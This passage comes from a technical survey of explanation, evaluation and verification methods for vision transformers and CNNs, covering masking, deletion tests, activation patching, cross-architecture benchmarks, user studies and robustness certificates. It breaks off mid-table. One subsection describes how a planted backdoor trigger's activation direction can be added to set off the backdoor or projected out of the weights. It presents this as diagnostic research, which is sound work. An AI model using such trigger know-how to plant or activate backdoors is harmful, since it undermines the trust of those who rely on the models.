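S(λ) = (1 / (N E[M])) Σ_n f(x ⊙ M_n) M_n(λ)

where M_n is one of N masks, with 1 for visible and 0 for black, and E[M] is the average mask value. If we ignore intermediate shades, this is simply the average score over the runs in which the pixel was visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. The masks start as small random grids, which the program enlarges smoothly and shifts by a random distance to avoid sharp edges. In one photograph of sheep, the map revealed that a ResNet-50 had taken a black sheep for a cow.

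RISE handles the two ears correctly, but its scores are informative only as differences from the average of all four scores in the table, 0.675. If each patch is visible half of the time, A gets (0.90 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.875, while an irrelevant patch C still gets 0.675. Subtracting the average score of the runs without the patch, as Wyatt and colleagues do, gives 0.40 for A and zero for C.

In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues adapted this idea to ViTs by dropping tokens instead of darkening pixels. The method builds its masks from the model's activations rather than at random. It collects the activations of all layers, groups them into 1,024 clusters, and for each cluster keeps the 98 of 196 tokens where the cluster's average activation is highest. A token's score is again the average over the runs that kept it. Each run takes less computation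 than normal because it processes half as many tokens, and as few as 128 masks gave good results. However, tokens with similar activations tend to appear in the same masks, so an irrelevant patch that always accompanied A would get the same score as A.

### Searching for a small set

Another approach is to find a few patches that preserve the prediction. *VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos et al., 2023) trains small networks, called gates, to read the hidden states of a frozen ViT and decide which patches to keep. A 12-layer model has 14 gates, and their decisions are multiplied together, so any one gate can remove a patch. A learned vector replaces the removed patches, because the ViT treats black patches as information. Training minimizes the number of patches kept while holding the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new predicted probabilities differ from the original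 ones, below 0.1.

In the example with two ears, this objective favours keeping only one. If "cat" and "not cat" are the only classes, removing one ear lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.85, which gives a divergence of about 0.01, well within the margin. Removing both ears gives 1.76. The mask would therefore mark one ear as necessary and the other as irrelevant, although they are interchangeable.

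Nalmpantis and colleagues tested the method on a ViT that counts red squares in a 3 by 3 grid. The model needs only the red squares or only the others, since either set is enough to determine the count. Of four methods, only theirs consistently marked one of these two sets. Training on one graphics processor took 10 hours for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and 18 hours for ImageNet. The method failed from some random starting points, for instance by masking the whole image.

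A program can build a set of regions greedily, without training, by adding the region that raises the score most at each step. For 196 patches, this takes 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 runs. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that greedy search can miss regions that are useful only together. For example, if the model needs both ears, adding either one alone doesn't raise the score at the first step. The paper's method instead samples whole sets of a fixed size, keeps the best ones and draws later samples from the regions that appear often in them. It uses a fixed number of runs but isn't guaranteed to find the best set.

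The table compares the cost of explaining one image for a ViT with 196 patches.

| Method | Model runs per image |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 197 |
| Token sampling | 1,024 with half the tokens, plus 1 |
| RISE, as run by Englebert and colleagues | 4,000 |
| Greedy search | 19,306 |
| KernelSHAP | more than 100,000 |
| Vision DiffMask | 1, after training the gates |
| Covert and colleagues' explainer | 1, after training two networks |

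### The deletion test

Removal can also test maps made by other methods. In the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues defined together with its counterpart, insertion, a program removes patches from the most to the least important according to the map. It records the probability of the predicted class after each step and calculates the area under the curve. With d patches and p_k for the probability after k removals, the area is

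AUC = (1/d) Σ_k (p_{k−1} + p_k) / 2, for k = 1 to d

A low area means the score fell early, so the map put influential patches first. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds patches in the same order, so a high area is better.

Adding two irrelevant patches, C and D, to the earlier example shows how redundancy affects both tests.

| Order in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
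|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The second map highlights one ear and ranks the other last, as might happen with a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set. It gets nearly the best possible insertion score but nearly the worst possible deletion score. A poor deletion score can therefore mean that a map highlights one sufficient set and leaves out its duplicate. Both tests also depend only on the order of the patches, not the size of their scores. Occlusion would rank these patches perfectly, even though it gives each ear 0.05 instead of 0.40.

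The deletion test has the same problem with fillers as the explanations it evaluates. When Jain and colleagues removed the patches that the ResNet's own LIME explanation ranked highest, its predictions changed about as fast as when they followed a random ranking. On the ViT with dropped tokens, following the model's own explanation clearly changed the predictions fastest. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that an oval region on a plain background could turn into a "balloon", so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

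Realistic fillers can change which explanation methods appear to work. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) replaces object parts with generated background, because a plain mask would preserve the part's outline. Some explanation methods had benefited from plain masks and lost that advantage. A deletion score can therefore be interpreted only if the filler is known, and comparing scores across architectures is risky when one model drops tokens and the other receives black squares.

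### Replacing activations

Inserting a single patch into an empty image removes the context that its token would normally use. In the full image, the token for a cat's ear gathers information from the rest of the head. Activation patching, whose name is unrelated to image patches, avoids this problem. It runs the model on two images, copies selected activations from one run into the other and lets the computation continue.

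Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use this to score patches with a method called CAAP:

1. Run the ViT on the photograph and on a blank image, and save the activations of every layer.
2. For one patch, copy its token and the neighbouring tokens from the photograph's run into the blank run, throughout the first two thirds of the layers.
3. Let the class token collect information from this mixture up to the last layer.
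4. Use the resulting score for the target class as the patch's score, and repeat for every patch.

Stopping after two thirds of the layers is a compromise. Izadi and colleagues found that attention within the same object, relative to attention elsewhere, increases in the early layers and decreases after the middle ones. Stopping at that point includes the early increase and leaves out much of the later mixing with the background.

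Testing patches one at a time would take a separate run for each. Izadi and colleagues instead give every patch its own class token in a single run. Each class token attends to the photograph's activations at its own patch and the blank image's activations everywhere else, but not to the other class tokens. The blank image's run can be reused for all images, so each explanation takes one normal pass and a second that needs somewhat more computation.

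If the two ears are redundant, each gets a high score on its own, so CAAP avoids occlusion's error. But a high score shows only that the activations at that position are enough to produce the class in a blank context. Those activations may contain information from other patches, as high-norm background tokens do. The score also does not show whether the model needed the patch in the original photograph.

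Testing combinations of activations takes as much computation as testing combinations of patches. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that, for language models, changing components one at a time takes one run each, while fully accounting for n interacting components would take 2ⁿ runs.

### Switching a known trigger on and off

An intervention can also target a pattern of activity instead of a position. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* does this for planted triggers. It takes pairs of images that are identical except for the trigger and averages the difference in activations at layer ℓ:

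r_ℓ = mean over pairs of (activations with trigger − activations without)

If the model represents the trigger as a direction in its activations, adding r_ℓ to a normal image should activate the backdoor, and subtracting it from a triggered image should restore the correct answer. A more permanent test removes the direction from the weights. With r̂ scaled to length 1, every matrix W that writes into the tokens becomes

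W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

After this change, no layer can write along r̂. The table shows averages over 33 tampered ViT-B/16 models whose backdoors originally worked at least 90% of the time. The models were trained on three datasets of small images.

| Intervention | Images | Attacker's class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | With trigger | 97.7% | 2.1% |
| Add direction to class token | Normal | 67.6% | – |
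| Add direction to all tokens | Normal | 93.7% | – |
| Subtract direction from class token | With trigger | – | 21.3% |
| Subtract direction from all tokens | With trigger | – | 53.8% |
| Remove direction from weights | With trigger | 6.7% | 64.7% |

Adding the direction to all tokens had nearly the same effect as the trigger. Removing it from the weights disabled most backdoors and lowered accuracy on normal images only from 82.8% to 82.0%, so general damage to the model does not explain the result. The exception was an attack on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, that blends a faint picture over the whole image. One direction was evidently not enough to describe that backdoor. After the edit, the model was still less accurate on images with a trigger than on normal ones, partly because the trigger also covers or distorts the image.

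Repeating the test layer by layer shows where the model processes the trigger. For triggers with a fixed pattern, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers. Adding it only to the class token had little effect at first and then became effective within two or three layers, which suggests that information about the trigger reaches the class token there. The depth varied between attacks but was similar across datasets for the same attack. Fine-tuned DeiT-S and Swin-S models behaved much the same. Swin has no class token, so the test used the average of all tokens instead.

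All of this requires knowing the trigger in advance, since nobody can make the pairs of images without it, so the paper presents the method as a diagnosis, not a defence. Someone who has isolated a trigger, for example by covering a suspicious patch, could use the method to find the layers involved and check whether a repair removed the mechanism. For unknown triggers, the paper proposes a separate check that needs only the model's weights, but this check is designed for faint triggers spread across the image, not local patches.

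## How reliable explanations are on each architecture

Different explanation methods usually produce different maps for the same prediction. Researchers have no ground truth for which patches a trained network used, so they judge maps by indirect measures. These measures often give conflicting results, and a method that does well on a CNN can do badly on a ViT.

### Faithfulness, localization and stability

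Faithfulness measures compare a map with the effect of removing parts of the image. One is the deletion test. Another, Faithfulness Correlation, replaces a random set of pixels, records how far the class score falls, and adds up the map's scores for those pixels. It repeats this with other random sets and calculates the correlation between the falls and the sums. A faithful map should produce a clearly positive correlation.

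Localization measures compare the map with the position of the object. In the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its highest pixel is inside the box around the object. A stricter measure is the share of the map's total score, or energy, inside the object's exact outline. With M_i for the score of pixel i, it is

energy on the object = Σ_{i in object} M_i / Σ_i M_i

Stability measures add slight noise to the image and record how much the map changes. Max-Sensitivity is the largest change over several noisy copies, so lower values are better.

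A map can match the object and still misrepresent the model, because localization measures don't test which parts of the image the model used. For example, the classifier that distinguished sheep from goats by the ground ignored the animals. A map that outlined every sheep would get a perfect localization score despite being completely wrong about this classifier, while a faithful map would highlight the grass and be scored as a miss.

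Localization scores can also be high for trivial reasons. Nishankar and colleagues' paper on HiLRP, their relevance method for hierarchical ViTs, included a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image as a control. The spot used neither the model nor the photograph, yet it scored higher than every real method on two common localization measures, because most of the photographs show one large object in the middle.

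Two accurate models with the same architecture can differ in where their class evidence appears. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) measures how well the class evidence in a ViT's patch tokens lines up with the object. One ViT-B/16 had 91.2% accuracy and an alignment score of 98.4%. Another, trained with an optimizer that favours solutions insensitive to small weight changes, had 92.4% accuracy but an alignment score of 6.4%. A method that reads evidence from the patch tokens would probably highlight the object in the first model and miss it in the second.

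### Thirteen methods on eight models

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, published by Nishankar and colleagues in August 2026, is the most direct comparison across architectures. It tests 13 explanation methods on eight pretrained models, using 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Six of the methods are based on input gradients, and three hide parts of the image (occlusion, RISE and LIME). The other four are Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, attention rollout and AttnLRP, the last two of which ran only on ViT-B/16.

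The table shows how often the explanation's highest-valued pixel was inside the object's box. The last two columns instead show how much of the explanation's energy was on the object.

| Model | Grad-CAM, hits | Grad-CAM++, hits | SmoothGrad, hits | LIME, hits | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93% | 49% | 85% | 87% | 56% | 40% |
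| Swin-B | 100% | 100% | 79% | 86% | 51% | 39% |
| PVT v2 | 84% | 88% | 92% | 86% | 43% | 53% |
| MaxViT-S | 100% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 44% |
| MobileViT-v2 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 70% | 44% | 92% | 80% | 39% | 54% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 55% | 56% | 92% | 90% | 27% | 57% |
| Random point or uniform map | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 18% | 18% |

A random point hits the box 61% of the time because the boxes cover more than half of the average image. Grad-CAM++ fell from 97% on ResNet-50 to 49% on ViT-B/16, which is worse than pointing at random. Ordinary Grad-CAM worked on ViT-B/16 but not on EfficientViT-B2. Plain gradients fell from 82% on the ResNet to 65% on ViT-B/16 and 58% on MaxViT-S.

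Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their hits on each model and compared the rankings for every pair of models. The average rank correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measure itself, because eight of the eleven methods hit the box at least 92% of the time on ResNet-50, so tiny differences determine their order. The failures of Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 and Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 are far too large to explain this way.

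The energy scores are much lower than the hit rates. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM hit the box in every image but put only half of its energy on the object. The group calculated energy for six of the 13 methods, and none of the six put more than 60% on the object on any model. The seven left out include all the methods that hide parts of the image. Energy outside the object is not always an error, since the model may be using the background. Before scoring, the group took the absolute value of every map, so evidence against a class counted as much as evidence for it.

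### Stable maps and unstable ones

Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a Max-Sensitivity of 0.09, but it hit the box only 64% of the time, barely more often than a random point. Its maps are stable because they are nearly flat and have little that could change, so stability alone doesn't show that a map is useful.

Grad-CAM++ was very unstable on ViT-B/16, with a Max-Sensitivity of 17.2, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 0.21 on Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues trace this to the weight it gives each position in a feature map:

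α = D₂ / (2D₂ + S)

D₂ is the second derivative of the logit at that position, and S adds up third derivatives multiplied by the feature values at all positions. If D₂ is 1 and S is −1.9, the weight is 10, but if S changes to −2.1, the weight becomes −10. The group argues that the denominator is more likely to approach zero with global attention, where every token contributes to S, than with Swin's windows. The pattern across models fits this account, but the group did not measure the denominators.

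A few images account for most of the average. In a second run on 100 images, the median stability score for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, the worst score was 523, and the method produced no usable map for 12 images. This run used a different implementation, which also lowered ordinary Grad-CAM's average from 1.94 to 0.27, so stability scores from different software are hard to compare.

### Limits of the benchmark

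The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness. Faithfulness Correlation averaged between −0.07 and 0.09 for every combination of method and model, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods (p = 0.57). To save computation, Nishankar and colleagues used 20 random sets of pixels per image instead of the software's default of 100. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so replacing them would rarely change the prediction much. With 20 sets, correlations between two unrelated quantities scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. The scores for individual images had nearly the same standard deviation, 0.22 to 0.25. Faithfulness Correlation, as configured, could not separate good maps from bad ones, so these results don't show that all the maps are equally unfaithful.

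On a second measure, which removes pixels in order of their scores, Grad-CAM got 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT-S. Differences between the methods on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

The group used a single random seed. The models also range from about 9 million to 88 million weights, so the results cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size. The number of images is unclear too, because most of the hit rates reappear in the HiLRP paper, where Nishankar and colleagues report using 100 images for the full comparison, not 1,000. With 100 images, the 49% for Grad-CAM++ would have a standard error of about 5 points instead of 1.6. That 49% would still be clearly below the method's 97% on ResNet-50, but many smaller differences in the table would not be reliable.

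A more practical difference between the methods is computing time. Grad-CAM took about 27 milliseconds per image, LIME 1.5 seconds and occlusion 11 seconds, but the slower methods were not consistently better at locating objects.

### Why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT

The two papers, which share several authors, disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. According to the HiLRP paper, linear attention leaves no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. In the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues checked the model and found a final map of 7 by 7 positions, the same size as Swin's. They attribute the failure to linear attention spreading information so evenly that the positions become hard to tell apart. Over 20 images, the relative variation between positions was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin.

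The benchmark's account of the feature map is more credible, because it rests on a direct check and Grad-CAM could not have produced scores without a map. If the final map were missing, the program would normally stop with an error, but it runs and returns a sharp spot in the wrong place. The benchmark's explanation of this failure is less certain. ViT-B/16 also mixes information globally, and Grad-CAM works there, although the program reads the map from an earlier point in that network. The group did not try other layers of EfficientViT, so an earlier one might work.

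HiLRP hit the object in 97% of images on EfficientViT-B2 and in at least 96% on Swin, PVT and MaxViT. On the plain ViT-B/16, it hit the object in only 70%, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM and 87% for LIME. Its maps also moved with the image more consistently than gradient maps. When Nishankar and colleagues shifted images by whole windows on Swin-T, HiLRP's maps before and after the shift had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

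They also compared the maps with estimated Shapley values for image segments. These values are a better reference than an outline because they depend on the model's behaviour, although hiding a segment from these models requires replacing it with filler. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
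| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Plain gradients | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

With 50 images and an uncertainty of about ±0.06, HiLRP clearly outperforms Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT-B2. Even HiLRP's best correlations are moderate, so its ranking of the segments often differs from the reference ranking.

### When the test decides the ranking

Deletion tests distinguish between explanation methods better than the benchmark's Faithfulness Correlation did. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) introduced BiCAM, which multiplies attention weights, value vectors and gradients in the last two thirds of a ViT's layers and keeps evidence against the class as negative scores. In their tests on ViT-B/16, they removed all 196 patches of each image twice, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. Their faithfulness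 score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. The table shows their ImageNet results, and its last column gives the overlap between the explanation map and the object.

| Method | Least important first | Most important first | Faithfulness | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| LRP, as adapted by Chefer and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
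| AG-CAM | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| BiCAM | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Rollout's maps matched the object better than LRP's but were less faithful. AG-CAM, an earlier method that combines attention with gradients, did slightly better than BiCAM on the usual deletion curve, which removes the most important patches first. BiCAM's small overall lead comes from the other curve.

Localization and faithfulness also conflict across BiCAM's own settings. On a dataset of scenes with several objects, spreading the attention weights more evenly raised its faithfulness from 0.46 to 0.49 but lowered the overlap from 0.37 to 0.21. Su and Luo chose the setting with the better overlap. They removed patches by replacing them with zeros instead of dropping the tokens, and they provided only example maps for DeiT and Swin. The scores therefore apply to one architecture and one kind of removal.

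How patches are removed can matter more than which explanation method is used. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) tested seven methods on a breast-MRI classifier built on DINOv3. They repeated the deletion test with several fillers and with attention masking, which stops the other tokens from using the removed patches. A lower area under the deletion curve is better.

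| Order of removal | Black | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, using a map to choose them was hardly better than choosing at random, probably because the black squares disrupted the prediction, as they did for the ResNet that Jain and colleagues tested. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, went from slightly worse than random to clearly better. The relative performance of Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout also changed with the removal method, but their confidence intervals overlap, so this is weaker evidence.

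Poolpol and colleagues point out a second problem. Rollout gives one map for all classes, whereas Grad-CAM gives a map for the class whose confidence the test measures. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than ordinary rollout's 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from its maps being specific to a class. Class-specific maps are useful in an explanation, but this advantage does not mean that Grad-CAM traces information through the network better.

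The maps' appearance did not predict these scores well. In one example with a malignant tumour, all the class-specific methods highlighted the tumour. Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than the others, yet Grad-CAM was one of the two most faithful methods overall. The classifier was only 57% accurate and the test set had 116 samples, so the ranking may not hold for other models.

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, report that Grad-CAM beat gradient-weighted rollout on all four of their Transformers. Their deletion scores for blood-cell images, where lower is better, support this for DeiT (0.38 against 0.52) and DINO (0.27 against 0.36), but rollout did better on ViT (0.42 against 0.60) and Swin (0.60 against 0.82). They also call DINO the easiest model to explain because it had the lowest deletion scores. Comparing deletion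 scores between models is riskier still, because a model that keeps its prediction when patches are missing gets a high score even with a perfect map. Part of the difference between models may therefore reflect robustness rather than the quality of the explanation.

### Checking that a map depends on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a check that takes less work, which is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compute the map again. For f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the input is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. If a map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it cannot help anyone debug the network.

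Some popular methods fail this check. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the maps of Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method for CNNs, barely changed, while Grad-CAM's changed a great deal. Multiplying the gradient by the input kept the outline of a bird visible throughout, because the outline is in the input. Passing is a necessary condition that even very simple methods should meet. HiLRP passes, and so does Grad-CAM on a ViT-B/16 for chest X-rays.

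A map can depend on the trained weights and still assign evidence to the wrong part of the image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, examined ViT classifiers with built-in explanations, which present a decision as evidence from parts such as a bird's head or wing. When they painted over a part with the average colour, existing models still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original evidence. Attention had carried this evidence from the rest of the image. When they encoded each part without the others, accuracy on bird species fell by 33 to 82 points, depending on the model.

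Tomczyk and colleagues then built a classifier that processes each part separately and combines parts only in pairs, which receive their own scores. The rank correlation between these scores and the effect of removing a part was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models. The classifier was also more accurate on average than the other models, so preventing parts from exchanging information need not reduce accuracy as much as it did for the Hindered Transformer.

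### Maps as a warning of wrong predictions

Hospitals often hope that a doctor will notice when a heat map highlights the wrong place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether the maps can warn of a classifier's errors. They trained a CNN (DenseNet-121) and a ViT-B/16 on X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated both models on images from that hospital and from hospitals in California and Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions.

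Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings with the CNN and 38.1% with the ViT. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point managed 88.8%. To test for a warning, the researchers calculated

E = share of the map's score inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

An E of 1 means that the map does not favour the chest. If implausible maps accompany mistakes, E should be lower for wrong findings than for correct ones. The table shows how well E and the model's confidence each separated correct from wrong positive findings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

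| Model and hospital | Grad-CAM map | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16, training hospital | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Adding E to a confidence-based detector tuned at the training hospital never helped meaningfully. For the CNN, it made the detector worse in Hanoi, because predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. Grad-CAM was a weak method for this ViT, so Chapagai and colleagues also used LIME and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Both methods scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on the ViT at all sites.

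E is a coarse summary, since a model can use the chest region and still misclassify a harmless shadow as a tumour. A doctor who examines the exact spot might notice more. But the result rules out a simple automatic alarm based on whether the map falls on the chest. Grad-CAM passed the random-weights check on both models.

### Can people find a shortcut they do not expect?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in CNNs and tested whether explanations would reveal them (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). In one case, they added a hospital tag to every training hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed more than 85% of predictions to that class, and as normal if no planted cue did this more than 10% of the time.

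If an X-ray contained the tag, the faulty model's maps usually highlighted it, but normal models often produced similar maps. The researchers measured how closely a map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For plain gradients on photographs of dogs, the faulty model scored 0.71 and the normal model 0.76. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore have mistaken a normal model for the faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was the shortcut.

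The group also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers for a faulty model.

| Participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
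| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Maps made people somewhat more cautious than predictions alone did, but the median participant stayed neutral about a model that should have been rejected. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", affects a class. Knowing about possible shortcuts helped only the people who used TCAV, which shows the suspected cue by name.

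Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain the information even if people cannot see it. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes, then trained a second classifier to tell from a single map whether a faulty or a normal model had produced it. On models it had not seen, this classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, where guessing would give 50%. On images of the affected class without the cue, it was right 84% of the time for the square and 90% for the stripe. But training it required dozens of models with the same known fault, which a developer looking for an unknown shortcut does not have.

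Other studies have also found little benefit for users. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (2021), people who used attribution maps to judge a classifier's answers about dog breeds did worse than the classifier alone. Scores in the Pointing Game also correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier did together. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated saliency maps the least effective of several kinds of explanation, partly because a map does not show how confident the model is. That study measured the surgeons' satisfaction, not whether they could find faults.

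User studies of people debugging ViTs with explanation maps seem to be rare, and the experiments with CNNs cannot show how well this would work. ViTs could be harder to debug because their tokens mix information from the whole image, but methods that trace the class through attention might help.

### Testing a suspicion

Maps are more useful to someone who already suspects a particular visible cue. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing them for images that contain the cue and for the class the cue is thought to favour. A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how much the choice of images matters. A model trained on images with a marker in one corner reached 98% accuracy with the marker and 63% without it. On marked images, the gradient map peaked in that corner 96% of the time and the Grad-CAM map 100% of the time. On unmarked images, the figures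 were 56% and 92%. For a model that had never seen the marker in training, neither method often pointed to the corner.

The comparison with a clean model guards against the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. If no clean model is available, the developer can add and erase the cue on the same images and measure how the prediction changes. Predictions that change with the cue confirm the suspicion, whatever the map looked like, but a bright spot on the cue is not evidence of a shortcut if the predictions stay the same.

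## Proving that a prediction cannot change

Adding or erasing a cue tests a model on a few changed images. A certificate covers every image in a stated set, including those that nobody thought of trying. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define the most common property, local robustness, for an image x as

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r implies argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x), for every x′

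Here f gives the logits, and argmax picks the class with the highest one. They measure distance by the largest change in any pixel value, so r = 1/255 lets each value move by one brightness step. Verifiers usually work with the margin, the logit of the predicted class c minus the highest other logit:

m(x′) = f_c(x′) − max_{k≠c} f_k(x′)

If the margin is positive for every allowed x′, the prediction cannot change.

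A search for counterexamples can disprove the claim that a prediction cannot change, but it cannot prove it. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a constraint solver to look for a single pixel value that would flip the prediction of small Transformers and CNNs. This search found one in 60% of 500 cases within 15 minutes per case, compared with 15% for a search that treated the model as a black box. The black-box search therefore missed an existing counterexample in at least about 225 cases, and the solver-based search may have missed others.

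### From ranges of pixels to ranges of logits

Verifiers compute with ranges of pixel values instead of single images. If every pixel value has a lower and an upper limit, so does any weighted sum of them, and so does the output of a ReLU. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for the margin. The true margin always lies inside this range, so a positive lower limit proves that the prediction cannot change. But the range can be far too wide, because the calculation ignores that different units depend on the same pixels.

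Suppose an input x varies between −1 and 1, and the margin is

m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so this method gives the margin a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that the prediction cannot change. But the two outputs can never both be 1, and the actual margin never falls below 0.5.

Linear bound propagation tracks such dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves 1, so the margin is at least 0.5.

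If the lines are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. For x ≥ 0, the second unit is zero and the margin is at least 0.5. For x ≤ 0, the first unit is zero and the result is the same. The verifier splits any undecided case again. A ReLU network has a finite number of units to split, so with unlimited time this method settles every question about it. However, each split can double the number of cases.

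*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest current verifiers combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the final bound as tight as possible. When a verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which means the model may or may not be robust.

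### Why attention is harder to bound

A ReLU depends on one number, and its graph consists of two straight lines. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both change with the image. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe the usual upper bound for one such product. If q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U, then

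qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U

The right side exceeds the true product by (q − q_L)(k_U − k). If both numbers vary between −1 and 1, then at q = 1 and k = −1 the product is −1, but the bound is 3. A second bound, k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L, is exact at that point but just as loose at q = −1 and k = 1.

Taking the lower of the two bounds at each point would be tighter, but the result is not a flat plane, and the number of cases grows exponentially as it is carried through many products. Liu and colleagues write the lower of two bounds a and b as a − ReLU(a − b), so they can reuse established methods for ReLUs. In 1,400 verification tasks on Transformers that classify text, the new bounds were clearly more precise for most tasks, but verification was somewhat slower.

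In ViT-B/16, each attention score is the sum of 64 of these products. The head then multiplies the resulting weights by the value vectors, which also depend on the image. The error of each bound grows with the product of the two ranges' widths, so loose bounds in one layer make those in the next much looser.

The softmax causes a different difficulty because its weights must sum to 1. Suppose a head attends to two patches with scores in the ranges 1 to 1.4 and 0 to 0.4. The first weight then lies between 0.646 and 0.802, and the second is one minus the first. If the patches have the values 1 and 2, the output is 2 minus the first weight. The table compares this exact range with the range a verifier gets by bounding each weight separately. The limits in the table are calculated from unrounded weights.

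| Method | Lowest output | Highest output | Width |
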